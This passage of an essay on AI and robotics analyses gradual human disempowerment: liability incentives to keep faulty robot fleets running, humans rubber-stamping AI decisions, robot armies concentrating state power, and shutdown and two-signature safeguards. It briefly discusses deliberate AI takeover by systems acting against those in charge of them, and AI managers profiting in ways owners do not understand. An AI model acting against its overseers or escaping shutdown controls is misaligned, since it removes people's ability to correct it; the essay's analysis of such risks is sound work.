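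Liability can make it more expensive to keep robots running than to stop them. The warehouse's fleet does about $385,000 worth of work a week. Suppose its managers discover a fault with a 3 per cent chance of causing $20 million in damages in the next week. The expected damages are $600,000, so stopping is cheaper. But a company with only $5 million in assets can't lose more than that. Its expected loss is $150,000, so it does better financially by carrying on. Compulsory insurance would help, because the insurer would have to pay the full amount and so would want the robots stopped.

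There is some evidence that operators stop their robots when they have a reason to. Waymo stopped its freeway trips, for example, though it could still offer trips on other roads. Stopping would be much harder for a company whose robots supplied a city's food, and a government might not want the company to stop.

Delegation can happen even if a person formally approves every decision. Someone who approves 500 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. At Andon Market, people at the lab had time to review Luna's recommendation to dismiss an employee, but the shop had only three employees. Owners have reason to replace an AI manager that loses money, but much less reason to replace one that makes money in ways they don't understand or at the expense of people outside the company.

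One objection to the final premise, that human influence shrinks, is that machines still depend on human suppliers. Until machines reach full closure, workers in the supply chain could in principle halt an automated industry by striking. But only people with the right jobs, such as technicians in chip factories, have this power, and it does little for a driver replaced by a robotaxi. The workers would also have to act together, even though each of them needs a wage.

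This is the least certain step, because people can also have influence through votes and shares, which don't require a job. Kulveit and colleagues respond that these kinds of influence support each other. Someone who owns the robots can spend the income on lobbying for laws that protect them, and voters may increasingly rely on AI systems to understand what those laws would do.

A deliberate takeover, by contrast, would require AI systems to act against the people in charge of them. Forethought notes that many routes to it involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure, so faster growth in robot production could bring the danger sooner. A reliable way to shut robots down would be valuable against a takeover but less useful against gradual disempowerment, because the losses from using it would be too great for anyone to accept.

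### Power without workers or soldiers

Robots could also concentrate power if they obeyed their owners perfectly. Binder points out that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and argues that this need has helped keep rulers accountable. A state whose machines supplied its income and its army would not need its citizens for either. He compares it to states that live off oil revenue, whose rulers can, and often do, ignore their people.

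The comparison supports his point only partly. Norway is rich in oil and still democratic, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that the institutions a country has before automation may matter a great deal. But even an oil state needs people to operate the wells and guard its rulers, so a fully automated state would go beyond what the comparison covers.

Soldiers also matter because they can refuse to fire on a crowd. A robot army would obey whoever held its software keys, which could be a handful of people. Denying AI legal personhood would not prevent this, because the robots would be government property all along.

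Companies would gain a similar independence from their staff. A company without workers needn't worry about strikes or whistleblowers. It would still need customers and a government to enforce its contracts, so it would be weaker than a state with its own robot army. But if a government relied on one company's robots for policing or food supplies, the company could threaten to withdraw them, and officials might hesitate to enforce the law against it.

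The balance of power between countries could shift too. Military power depends on industrial capacity, and Binder argues that a small country with automated industry could field more firepower than a much more populous one without it. If production doubles every year, he adds, a two-year head start means four times the output. The same head start gives 2.3 times the output if doubling takes 20 months, and only 1.4 times if it takes four years. Forethought likewise warns that if industrial growth were fast, a country with a lead in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive military and economic advantage.

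In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments would have a structural advantage. One reason they might is that they can hold down consumption to reinvest more. At the growth rates Binder calculates, an economy that reinvested everything would grow 32-fold in five years, while one that reinvested half would grow eightfold. Democracies might feel pressure to cut their citizens' consumption to keep up, at a time when those citizens were losing the power to object.

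Binder doesn't think any of this is inevitable. The same machines could build houses and hospitals, and he thinks they could give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American within a decade or so of full automation. Whether they did would depend on politics, and therefore on who controlled the machines before people lost their bargaining power.

Some protections against a machine takeover could make concentrated power worse. If one official can shut down every robot in a country, a rogue AI is easier to stop, but that official can also shut off a rebellious city's robots. One remedy is to require two signatures for any update to police or military robots, for example from the government and an independent court. Shutting a robot down could require only one. Requiring two signatures for updates would make it harder for a single person to turn the robots against the public, but it would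 also delay urgent repairs. It would fail if the government appointed the judges.
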